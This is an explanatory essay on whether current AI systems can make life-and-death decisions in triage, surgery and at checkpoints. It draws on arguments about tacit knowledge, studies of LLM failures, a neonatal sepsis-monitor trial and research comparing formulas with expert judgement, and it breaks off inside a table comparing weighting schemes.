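# Can current AI systems make life-and-death decisions? Human judgement, narrow success and general competence

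## What does a life-and-death decision demand of whoever makes it?

A life-and-death decision is a choice that, if wrong, can directly kill someone or fail to save someone whom a better choice would have saved. Nurses, doctors, pilots, drivers and soldiers make such choices, and so do some machines. A car's emergency brake can act before the driver does, and a public defibrillator gives or withholds an electric shock based on its analysis of a person's heartbeat. Because of advances in artificial intelligence (AI), hospitals, carmakers and armies could now hand more of these choices to machines, and people disagree about how far they should do so.

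Life-and-death decisions differ greatly in what they require of whoever makes them, and people who disagree about whether machines can make such decisions often have different ones in mind. The disagreement is older than today's systems. Some hold that good judgement in these cases depends on experience, a feel for people and knowledge that nobody can write down, so no engineer can build it into a machine. Others point to the tasks at which machines already match or beat trained people, and expect machines to do the same at more tasks.

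### Three decisions

A man collapses on a station platform. A passer-by takes the defibrillator from the wall and sticks its two pads to his chest. The device records the heart's electrical activity through the pads and computes whether the rhythm is one that a shock can stop. If it is, the device charges. Most models then prompt the passer-by to press a button, while fully automatic ones deliver the shock themselves.

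A triage nurse, who sorts patients by urgency, has eleven people in the waiting room and one free bed. A teenager with a broken wrist is screaming. A woman who complains of indigestion looks grey and is sweating, and her husband keeps answering for her. An old man has told the receptionist that he doesn't want to be any trouble.

A soldier stands at a checkpoint at dusk, and a car comes towards him without slowing. The driver may be planning an attack, or he may have missed the signs, have bad brakes, or be rushing a sick child to a doctor. The soldier has a rifle, rules about when he may use it, and a few seconds to decide.

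### The abilities involved

All three decisions begin with perceiving the situation. The nurse has to notice skin colour, breathing, posture and the noise of the room as well as the numbers on a monitor, and the soldier has to look at a windscreen in poor light. The decision-maker then needs stated knowledge of the kind found in textbooks and standing orders, such as that a heart attack can feel like indigestion, or that a soldier must not fire on civilians who take no part in the fighting.

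An experienced nurse may also sense that the grey woman is sicker than her blood pressure suggests, without being able to explain why. This is tacit knowledge, which a person can use to act or judge but cannot fully put into words. The nurse needs social judgement too, which means working out what other people mean, intend, need or can bear, and acting on it. The old man's politeness may hide severe pain. The husband may be helping, or he may be keeping his wife from saying something. The decision at the checkpoint depends mostly on judging the driver's intent, because the same car at the same speed may be a threat or an accident.

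Both the nurse and the soldier must also weigh values. If the nurse gives the bed to the woman, somebody else waits longer and may get worse. The soldier has to weigh the lives of his own unit against the life of a driver who may have done nothing wrong, and he can't work out from any measurement of the car how much risk he ought to accept for a stranger. Finally, both need to notice when a case is unlike the ones they know. A nurse who sees a pattern of symptoms that fits nothing in her experience can stop, call a doctor and question her first impression. Someone without that ability will apply the usual answer just as confidently to a case where it doesn't hold.

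The defibrillator needs very little of this. It needs perception of a single electrical signal and stated knowledge about which rhythms respond to a shock, but it doesn't have to infer anyone's intentions. People supply most of the rest. The passer-by saw that the man had collapsed and was not asleep. Engineers and cardiologists had already weighed the harm of a missed shock against the harm of a needless one, and had set the device accordingly.

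### Bounded tasks and general competence

The defibrillator's job is a bounded task, which means that someone has stated its inputs, aim and conditions of use in advance. A system's operating limits are the stated conditions in which its makers intend it to work. Engineers of driverless cars call them the "operational design domain". A defibrillator's makers promise nothing outside its limits, which include an unresponsive patient, pads on bare skin and nobody moving the body during the analysis.

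Anyone who hands a task to a machine has to give it a formal specification, which states the task in explicit rules, quantities or objectives that the machine can follow or that people can score it against. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test systems that act on their own, describes two old problems with machines that reason over symbols. Designers struggle to translate the real world into symbols accurately and in time to be useful, and to represent real-world processes in a form that a machine can reason with. A designer can easily turn a heart rhythm into numbers, but would struggle to do the same for a husband who keeps answering for his wife, and would first have to know that this mattered.

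A bounded task can still be hard, or dangerous to get slightly wrong. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A 4% failure rate means some rework on a factory line, but in triage it would put about one patient in 25 in the wrong place in the queue.

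General competence is the ability to do well in varied and unfamiliar situations, beyond the tasks a person has trained for or been tested on. It comes in degrees, and everyone's is limited. A hospital that hires a triage nurse relies on her having a good deal of it. The hospital expects her to cope with a patient with whom she shares no language, a power cut or a fight in the corridor, though the job description mentions none of these.

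### Three ways for a machine to reach an output

The simplest machine follows a rule, written in code by a person, to take a certain action if certain conditions hold. A triage rule might move any adult whose blood oxygen is below a set level into a more urgent category. Anyone can inspect such a rule and see why the machine gave the answer it did. But Lassiter and Bent note that systems built purely from condition-action rules can act only in situations their designers fully considered beforehand.

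A model trained for one task learns from examples instead. To build one that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, for example, developers collect many thousands of images on which doctors have marked the right answer, and feed them through a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight. When the network's answer is wrong, a training procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the next answer comes closer. After enough rounds, the early layers respond to edges and simple shapes and the later ones to more complex patterns, though nobody wrote rules for detecting any of these. For a new image, the model returns a number, such as 0.83, and an alarm sounds if the number is above a threshold that a person chose in advance. The formal specification is now in the labelled examples and the scoring.

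A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, and often images, that produces text in reply to a prompt. LLMs are the main kind of general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that can do a wide variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. An LLM first learns to predict how passages of text continue, and in doing so picks up a broad stock of facts and patterns. Its developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can check. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the nurse typed in her notes on the grey woman, an LLM would build its reply piece by piece, each piece depending on the notes and on what it had already written. The reply might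 end with an urgency category and a list of reasons, even if nobody had programmed the LLM for triage. Bengio and colleagues report that such systems sometimes give inconsistent outputs for identical inputs, which a hand-written rule does not do.

### What the strongest systems can do in autumn 2026

Claims about what machines cannot do go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, reported that most experts thought general-purpose AI could not do useful work with robots, such as housework. Part of that judgement no longer holds after the Mercedes-Benz result, although a production line is far more orderly than a kitchen.

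In November 2026 the leading general model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on an index that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, compiles from a range of evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the previous Astra had already answered 96% of the questions on a graduate-level science test and 97.6% of those in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the company's new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Both companies are describing products they sell. Still, any argument that assumes machines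 cannot do difficult intellectual work now rests on a false premise.

Two other results bear more closely on life and death. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question, and GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting guessed 59% of the time. The test covers general facts, not patients, so it cannot predict an error rate in a hospital. But a system that usually guesses when it should hold back is weak at something very close to noticing an unfamiliar case. In a separate test, Astra tried each of a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports five times. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites figures from OpenAI showing that the model got 62.5% of them right every time. At least one attempt therefore failed on more than a third of the questions, which matters more for the soldier,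 who cannot take back a shot, than for an analyst, who can run the question again.

The pace of improvement is uncertain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in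 October 2026*, 2026).

METR cautioned that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and so may overstate the real gain. Triage decisions are harder to verify. If the old man dies at midnight, the hospital learns that he should have gone first, but if he suffers for three hours and recovers, perhaps nobody ever learns it. A soldier at the checkpoint who holds fire and survives may never find out who was in the car. Developers and evaluators therefore have fewer clear right answers for training and testing AI systems on such decisions.

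### Three separate questions

People who argue about AI in hospitals and on battlefields tend to treat three questions as one: whether a machine can do a task, whether doing it shows general competence, and whether the task requires general competence. A person can answer yes to any one of these and no to the others. A defibrillator, for example, can do its job, but its success is no evidence that it could do any other, and the job doesn't require general competence.

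Enthusiasts tend to infer general competence from success at particular tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition and still be hopeless at deciding whether to shoot at a checkpoint, because the definition doesn't cover all economically valuable work and such decisions are a tiny part of it. So even someone who fully accepts OpenAI's claim still has to ask how well the system does at the particular task.

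The abilities people use to do a job are not always the ones the job requires. Strong chess players rely heavily on a feel for the position, but computers first beat the world champion largely by calculating vastly more moves than he could. Sceptics overlook this possibility when they conclude that a machine cannot do triage because, unlike a nurse, it cannot use tacit knowledge or read people. A list of what good nurses do cannot settle whether triage resembles chess in this respect; that requires measuring how patients fare.

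The answer also depends on how the task is defined. Suggesting an urgency category from the patient's age, complaint and vital signs, for a nurse to confirm, is a bounded task that a machine might do well with two or three of the six abilities. Running the waiting room until morning is a different job, and nobody could list its inputs in advance. A hospital that buys a machine for the narrower task still needs somebody on duty with the time and skill to notice the grey woman's husband and the silent old man.

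## Can machines learn what experts know but cannot put into words?

An experienced nurse who senses that the grey woman is in danger often cannot say how she knows. Some philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists conclude from cases like hers that no machine will ever have an expert's skill. They argue that experts act on knowledge they cannot fully state, and that a machine can use only what somebody has stated for it. If both claims are true, machines cannot have the experts' knowledge or make any life-and-death decision that depends on it.

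Few people deny that experts know more than they can state, though that doesn't mean their hunches are usually right. Most of the disagreement is about the claim that machines need everything stated explicitly. This was broadly true of the rule-following programs of the 1970s, but it is much less true of systems that learn from examples.

### The argument from Polanyi to Denning

The argument starts with *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His first example, as Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues recount in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), was that people can pick a familiar face out of a million others but usually cannot say how they do it. A witness using a police Identikit builds a likeness by choosing a nose, a mouth and a hairline from a stock of drawings. This conveys the face, but only because the witness can match each drawing against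 the face she remembers, and she cannot explain how she does the matching. Polanyi summarised the point as "we can know more than we can tell". He also held that all stated knowledge depends on unstated knowledge, because somebody has to understand a rule and see how it applies.

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, used this kind of thinking to criticise AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that programs working with symbols and rules would fail, because skilled people rely on a practical, bodily grasp of their situation that rules cannot capture. He and his brother Stuart later described five stages in learning a skill. A novice nurse follows rules that require no feel for the situation, such as calling a doctor when a patient's temperature passes a set figure. An advanced beginner also recognises things that only experience teaches, such as the sound of laboured breathing.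 A competent nurse chooses a goal and a plan, and ignores what doesn't bear on them. A proficient nurse sees at once what matters but has to work out what to do, while an expert sees both immediately. If the Dreyfuses are right, an engineer who interviews an expert and writes down the rules she gives mostly records the ones she used as a beginner.

The computer scientist Peter Denning argues in *Turing's Mistake* (2026) that machine learning cannot learn some kinds of tacit knowledge. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, his publisher's announcement of the book, lists five domains: common sense, our daily dealings with other people and our surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. His evidence on common sense is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down everyday facts in a form that computers could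 use. Expert systems apply rules that engineers have drawn from interviews with experts. After 40 years Cyc had 25 million entries, but Denning says these still did not supply enough common sense to turn expert systems into real experts.

Cyc is good evidence that people cannot write common sense down item by item, but much weaker evidence about machines that acquire knowledge in other ways. Denning tries to cover those machines too with what he calls the representation problem. A computer can process only what somebody has encoded in physical form, and he argues that tacit knowledge resists encoding. In his example, a virtuoso violinist cannot tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music. But a recording can capture what she does without her explaining it, and a machine can learn from the recording. Denning answers that a robot that copied her would still not grasp how she feels when she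 plays. That may be true, but a surgical patient needs the surgeon to cut in the right place, whatever the surgeon feels.

Denning also expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own that people cannot read. If so, machines can hold unstated knowledge, and the remaining question is whether it can serve the same purpose as an expert's.

### Learning from examples instead of rules

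Polanyi thought that a skill nobody can specify passes from master to apprentice by example. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, retells Polanyi's account of students learning to read X-rays. The students rely on the expert's explanations to see what is in the image, but they understand those explanations only as they learn to see it. Smith concludes that AI built on a purely verbal and logical picture of knowledge will never match people who respond to many connected clues at once. He even lists reading medical scans among the tasks at which single-purpose AI will never have any success.

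A network can learn from X-rays that doctors have marked without the doctors having to put their knowledge into words. Its developers need a record of what the doctors decided and, ideally, of what happened to the patients.

Smith has a separate objection that does apply to learning from examples. He argues that organisms, families and conversations are complex systems, and that no data about their past can represent how they will behave in future. Taken literally, his argument would rule out any statistical prediction about a patient.

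Machines can now recognise even faces, Polanyi's example of something people know but cannot put into words. Chuma and colleagues describe a commercial system that recognises up to 30 people at once. It turns each face into a list of numbers that nobody can interpret and compares it with the lists in its memory. Two of the paper's four authors are from the company that sells the memory, but face recognition is now so common that we hardly need to rely on their account.

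Polanyi also held that scientists must have an unstated sense of what they are looking for, since otherwise they could neither choose a problem nor pursue it. In 1976 Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, replied that a searcher needs only a way of generating candidates and a test that picks out the right one. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, works like this. Networks trained on expert games and self-play suggest promising moves, and the rules determine who has won.

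Simon and his colleague Allen Newell also held that people could in principle state the hints that guide such a search. Chuma and colleagues point out that this is not true of the strongest programs, whose networks rank moves without providing reasons. The knowledge is still tacit, but it is now in the network instead of the player. Engineers can build tacit knowledge into a network only where they can reliably test its choices. In Go, the final score provides that test. Triage has no equivalent, since a hospital may never learn whether a nurse chose well.

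Cheng (2026) reverses the old argument in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. If a list of readable rules could fully describe what an LLM does, that list would amount to an expert system. But expert systems have proved much weaker than LLMs, so no such list can exist, and whatever makes LLMs better must be something the rules leave out.

This proves less than Cheng claims. The failure of the expert systems that people managed to build cannot show that every possible list of rules would fail, including lists too long for any team to write. It does give good reason to think that LLMs can do things nobody has been able to specify by hand. That is enough to refute the premise that machines need everything stated, but it leaves open how much of an expert's knowledge they can learn.

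### Knowledge that nobody has got round to stating

Whether a machine can learn tacit knowledge from examples depends on why the knowledge is tacit. Harry Collins, a British sociologist who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, distinguished three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). People leave relational tacit knowledge unstated because of how they happen to deal with one another. For instance, nobody has asked about it, or nobody has realised that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by living among its members.

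Collins's example of relational knowledge is the TEA laser, a high-voltage gas laser that many scientists tried to build from circuit diagrams. Collins and Thorne (2026) explain in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* why these attempts failed. The diagram shows a wire running from a capacitor, which stores electric charge, to the upper electrode. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so builders stood it on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the wire short, and a short wire has low inductance, so it does little to oppose a sudden change in current. A builder could get this right without knowing anything about inductance, and the explanation appeared in writing only later.

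A model trained only on the diagrams would repeat the builders' mistake. A model might find the pattern if it were trained on photographs of both working and non-working lasers, but someone would have to take those photographs first.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM could recover experts' unstated knowledge from a record of what they did. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert maths tutors and turned their answers into a three-step procedure for responding to a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave 320 tutoring conversations, with replies written by novices and experts, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. They then showed the resulting guidance to people who had never tutored maths.

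Without guidance, the newcomers' replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' on a ten-point scale. With the procedure from the interviews, the gap was 0.43 points. With GPT-4o's guidance, the newcomers' replies scored 0.09 points above the experts', a difference too small to be meaningful.

The extra gain came from more caring replies. Under GPT-4o's guidance, tutors should acknowledge the pupil's effort and finish with encouragement, whereas the procedure from the interviews lists these among many options. The replies were not significantly more useful under one set of guidance than the other. GPT-4o also did the scoring and may favour replies that follow its own advice, though the researchers report consistent results with other LLMs. The study suggests that some knowledge stays tacit only because experts are poor at describing what they do. But it covers only short written replies to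 children's sums, and there is no such record of what a nurse notices when glancing around a waiting room.

### Skill in the hands

Collins thinks that machines can reproduce somatic knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle. In his view, physics can fully explain how to ride, and the only reason people cannot follow the explanation as they ride is that they calculate too slowly. Cheng disputes this with the story of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. Each of his cuts depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the force of the last stroke and much else, all of which affect one another. Cheng argues that no number of if-then rules can capture such continuous dependence. Equations can describe it, though, so this is a problem for hand-written rules more than for formal description in general. Collins and Cheng differ less about robots, since Cheng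 holds that robots became dexterous through imitation and trial and error after rule-based programming had failed.

Surgery is a demanding test of whether machines can learn such skills. In 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported on SRT-H, a surgical robot that had learned part of a gallbladder removal from human demonstrations: clipping and cutting the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. One network chooses the next step and outputs it as an instruction in ordinary language, and a second uses that instruction and the camera images to move the instruments. SRT-H completed the task on all eight gallbladders in the test without a person taking over.

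The team worked on pig gallbladders outside a living body, so there was none of the bleeding or breathing movement that helps make an operation dangerous. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Denning's claim that people cannot pass on their performance skills to machines, because the team passed on a delicate skill by demonstrating it. Eight successes on dead tissue do not show whether the robot could cope with a torn artery in a living patient.

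### What a community knows

Collins does not expect machines to have collective tacit knowledge in the foreseeable future. His main example is a paper he sent to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists. Its author, a physics professor, attacked the standard type of detector, in which light travels through a vacuum. One of the physicists remarked that the man clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all chose to ignore the paper.

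When Collins asked them why, they told him they had never heard of the journal or the author, and had never come across a similar article by him. The author had achieved little in science, and the journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of names. The style was subtly wrong. The paper also looked like a typical crank's attack on relativity, and physicists had long ago stopped taking such attacks seriously. Collins added a reason of his own, that a physicist's training directs attention to some journals and questions and away from others.

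Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to judge in this way mainly through conversation, in small groups whose members trust one another. LLMs learn from written text and take no part in these conversations. A database might supply half the list, such as an author's record or how often a journal cites itself, but Collins and Thorne argue that nobody would know where to set the threshold, and that a purely statistical filter would throw out every radical new idea. Physicists do make exceptions, as when they gave a hearing to Joe Weber, who claimed that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

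This account of how physicists judge is convincing, but Collins and Thorne report no test of whether an LLM can sort fringe papers from sound ones. Hospitals have similar collective knowledge. Everyone on a ward may know that when a particular doctor says she is "slightly concerned", the patient is in serious trouble. A system that reads only the notes would miss this, but one that also heard the staff talking might learn it. Collins and Thorne accept that models which handle speech could pick up more of what communities know, but they think this would be dangerous unless somebody controlled whose talk the models learned from, as groups of experts do by deciding whom to admit.

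### New puzzles and old answers

Collins and Thorne also tested LLMs on a problem that nobody had written about, which they adapted from the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. She should switch because her first choice had a 1/3 chance of being right, which leaves a 2/3 chance that the car is behind the remaining door. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were glass. It still advised switching for the usual reason, although the contestant could see where the car was. About a year later, LLMs answered this version correctly.

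In April 2025 Collins and Thorne described a version of the Monty Hall puzzle played by survivors of an apocalypse, and asked whether the contestant should switch doors. All 20 LLMs they tested said yes, and none mentioned that she might now prefer a goat. Collins and Thorne also asked people the same question, after explaining the original puzzle, and used ten of the 14 replies. All ten said that a goat might be worth more than a car. Several correctly advised the contestant to keep her first door, which has a 2/3 chance of hiding a goat.

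The contrast is striking, but the experiment was small. Most of the 20 LLMs were versions of a few companies' products, so their answers are hardly 20 independent results. Collins and Thorne discarded four human replies, including a bare "yes", a bare "no" and two that disputed the original solution. Two of the people whose replies they kept noticed the goat's value but wrongly thought the remaining doors were equally likely to hide the car. The wording also invites an answer to the famous puzzle, so an LLM that gave one may have known that hungry people value goats but misjudged the purpose of the question.

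Collins and Thorne explain the failure and the earlier improvement in the same way. They attribute the improvement either to online discussion of the glass doors, which entered the models' training text, or to a correction that developers put in by hand. On this view, LLMs seem to be getting cleverer because people have written more, and they will fail again at the next problem nobody has discussed. Collins and Thorne predicted that LLMs would handle the goat version differently within a year or two if people read and discussed their paper.

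Too much text can also cause errors, which Collins and Thorne call overshadowing. They use an example from Nikhil Anand, who told GPT-4o that a dead cat is put in a box with a nuclear isotope and asked for the probability that the cat is alive when the box is opened a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%, the standard answer to Schrödinger's puzzle about a living cat. A similar error could occur in a hospital if a patient gave a textbook account of indigestion with one detail that pointed to the heart.

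Some evidence fits their explanation less well. Collins himself invented a version of Monty Hall with solid doors, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT solved it, and he and Thorne admit they don't know how. Chuma and colleagues report a much larger result from July 2026, when somebody used the Fable model to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. If nobody had found one before, the model could not have copied the answer from earlier writing on the problem.

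Collins and Thorne can reply that mathematics has fixed rules and exact checks, and they already accept that computers may contribute to such fields. They also accept that better design, larger scale and better training improve LLMs. This leaves them with a narrower and more plausible claim, that LLMs are weakest where a problem is new, nobody has written about it and no test identifies the right answer. Decisions in a crowded waiting room or at a checkpoint often meet all three conditions.

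### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings to see whether it has learned something or merely repeats text. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge, by which a system tacitly knows a rule if it contains no statement of the rule but has an internal structure that makes it follow the rule. Davies required that the system's inputs and outputs mean something, that one mechanism produce all the answers that depend on the same fact, and that inputs with the same meaning share some property that activates that mechanism. He thought that neural networks lacked the shared property, because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. Budding argues that similar representations are enough, and that LLMs have them.

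Two models could both answer "Paris" whenever anyone asks where the Eiffel Tower is, even if one has memorised an answer to each wording of the question and the other uses a single stored fact. Nobody could tell which was which from the answers alone. But if an engineer altered the stored fact, every answer about the tower's location would change, whereas altering one memorised answer would leave the others unchanged.

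Budding relies on a 2022 experiment of this kind by Meng and colleagues, who edited a small part of GPT-J, an early LLM. When they changed a fact, the model's answers to rephrased questions about it mostly changed too, and its answers on other subjects mostly stayed the same. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

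Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to rephrased questions, and some changed the answers to unrelated ones. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so Meng and colleagues may not have located the stored fact.

Davies's definition of tacit knowledge is also much less demanding than Polanyi's concept. Anyone can put into words that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and GPT-J's knowledge of this fact is tacit only because no programmer can read it off the weights. The experiment is evidence against the view that LLMs just repeat stored sentences, but it has no bearing on whether they could acquire a nurse's feel for a sick patient.

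Better experiments could show whether LLMs improve by themselves or only because people write more. Researchers could invent a hundred puzzles like the goat puzzle, publish half of them with solutions, keep the rest secret, and try successive models on both. Improvement only on the published puzzles would support Collins and Thorne, while equal improvement on the secret ones would count heavily against them. To test for collective knowledge, researchers could give an LLM new physics papers before any expert had commented on them in writing, and compare its choices with the experts' and with what later became of the papers.

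### Sick infants, their nurses and a heart-rate monitor

A hospital can ask more directly whether fewer patients die when staff use the machine. Research on premature infants is unusually helpful here because some researchers drew out what nurses knew and others tested whether using a machine reduced deaths.

Premature infants are prone to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its first signs are faint. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care units sometimes sensed an infection before tests confirmed it, but struggled to say how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied these nurses and in 1993 published a method for drawing "concrete assessment indicators" from the nurses' intuition. According to the project's record on Grantome, a database of research grants, they planned to summarise their interviews in a profile of nurses' decisions and have novice and experienced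 nurses evaluate it.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same interview method for a different illness, necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that killed between 20% and 40% of the infants who developed it. Militello's team interviewed 14 nurses whom managers had named as experts and five with less experience. They asked each nurse to recall one infant whom she had rightly suspected of having the disease, rather than to give general rules. The interviewers built a timeline with her and asked what she had noticed and thought at each point. They then asked about a false alarm and a case she had missed.

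Nursing textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without identifying the early ones, but the nurses had a sense of the order. They watched an infant more closely when its belly swelled or its stool contained hidden blood, although either sign can be harmless. If two or more such signs came with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. A hard or discoloured belly was an emergency. Militello could set all this out on one page. Much of the nurses' knowledge was therefore relational in Collins's sense, and had stayed tacit because nobody had asked about it in the right way.

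One entry in Militello's list of signs is "Look of the baby". A trainee learns from it that the infant's look matters, but not what to look for, and a program that followed the list would need a nurse to judge the baby's look. The study also calls for caution. Militello found few differences between the expert nurses and the less experienced ones, perhaps because two years is long enough to learn the pattern. The nurses were also describing cases whose outcome they already knew, which is easier than spotting the next sick infant.

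The machine for detecting sepsis was based on heart rate patterns rather than on what nurses knew. Moorman and colleagues had found that early in sepsis a premature infant's heart rate often varies less than usual and briefly slows from time to time. They built a statistical model that converted these changes into a probability of sepsis within the next 24 hours, and validated it at another hospital. This is hard to reconcile with Smith's view that data about organisms can never represent their future behaviour.

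In 2011 they published a randomised trial that compared standard monitoring with standard monitoring plus a display of the risk estimate, in infants who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth. In *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, the team later stressed that the display came with no alarms, thresholds or required response.

*Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* reports that 10.2% of infants died under standard monitoring and 8.1% with the display, or about one fewer death for every 48 infants. After an infection, the death rates were 19.6% and 11.8%.

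The monitor had not learned the nurses' tacit knowledge. Its estimate was based on heartbeat patterns that are hard to judge by eye at the bedside, not on an infant's colour, activity or look. So a machine can improve a life-and-death decision without knowing what the experts know, if it has other useful information. But doctors and nurses still made the decisions, choosing whether to order tests or start treatment after seeing the number and examining the infant. The trial measured what the number added to their judgement. It had no group in which the number alone decided the treatment, so it does not show how infants would fare without the staff's judgement.

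## When do simple rules beat experienced judgement?

Psychologists have often compared experts' predictions with a formula's predictions about the same cases, rather than giving the experts the formula's result to use, as the trial with premature infants did. The results cast doubt on the view that experience is indispensable. Experts who cannot say how they know something cannot easily check whether they are right, and their unstated knowledge may include prejudices, bad habits and the memory of one unforgettable patient.

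### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made this comparison famous in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by simple statistical models with forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, of outcomes such as academic success or violence. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the models were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the psychologists had. Meehl thought this was partly because people neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in general. For example, a psychologist who finds a patient's story alarming may predict violence even if only one in 50 similar patients ever becomes violent.

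Meehl called prediction by experts clinical and prediction by formula mechanical. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures* describes the clinical method as one in which a person thinks the case over informally and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. The mechanical method uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to reach the decision. It doesn't require a computer, so a nurse who adds up points on a card is making a mechanical prediction. The data can include human impressions, such as an interviewer's ratings, as long as the procedure for combining them is fixed.

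The largest comparison is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues that pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 63 studies and the clinical method in eight, while the other 65 showed no real difference. On average, mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate.

The most common result was therefore a draw, which still counts against the view that a formula cannot do an expert's job. The formulas were often wrong, though less often than the people. The predictions ranged from throat infections and suicide attempts to college grades and job turnover, and few of these resemble a decision that someone must make in seconds with the patient in front of them.

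### Why crude sums do well

Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, found that the formula need not even be a good one. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared two kinds of formula. A proper linear model multiplies each fact about a case by a weight and adds up the results, using the weights that best fit past outcomes. An improper one does the same with weights chosen by a cruder method. The weights can simply be equal, provided that the facts are first put on a common scale.

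One of Dawes's examples was the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where professors rated graduate students some years after admission. The admissions committee's opinions of the applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with these ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A proper model based on a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38, and giving the same three facts equal weights raised this to 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, but Dawes reports a similar gap in a larger study, in which 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades. Their average correlation was 0.33, against 0.60 for equal weights, and none of them did better than the equal-weight formula.

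Equal weights can beat fitted ones when the sample is small, because the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in it. Dawes suggests that a formula needs 15 or 20 past cases for each fact it uses before fitting the weights is worthwhile. Equal weights beat people mainly because a formula weighs the facts the same way every time, which people don't do.

Suppose a doctor scores two signs of danger, trouble with breathing and trouble with circulation, from 0 to 10, and records of past patients show that breathing matters twice as much. Patient A scores 10 for breathing and 4 for circulation, and Patient B scores 7 and 5.

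| How the scores are combined | Patient A | Patient B | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing counts double (the best weights) | 24 | 19 | A |
| Both count equally | 14 | 12 | A |
| Circulation counts double (the wrong way round) | 18 | 17 | A |
| Circulation counts double for A, breathing for B | 18 | 19 | B |

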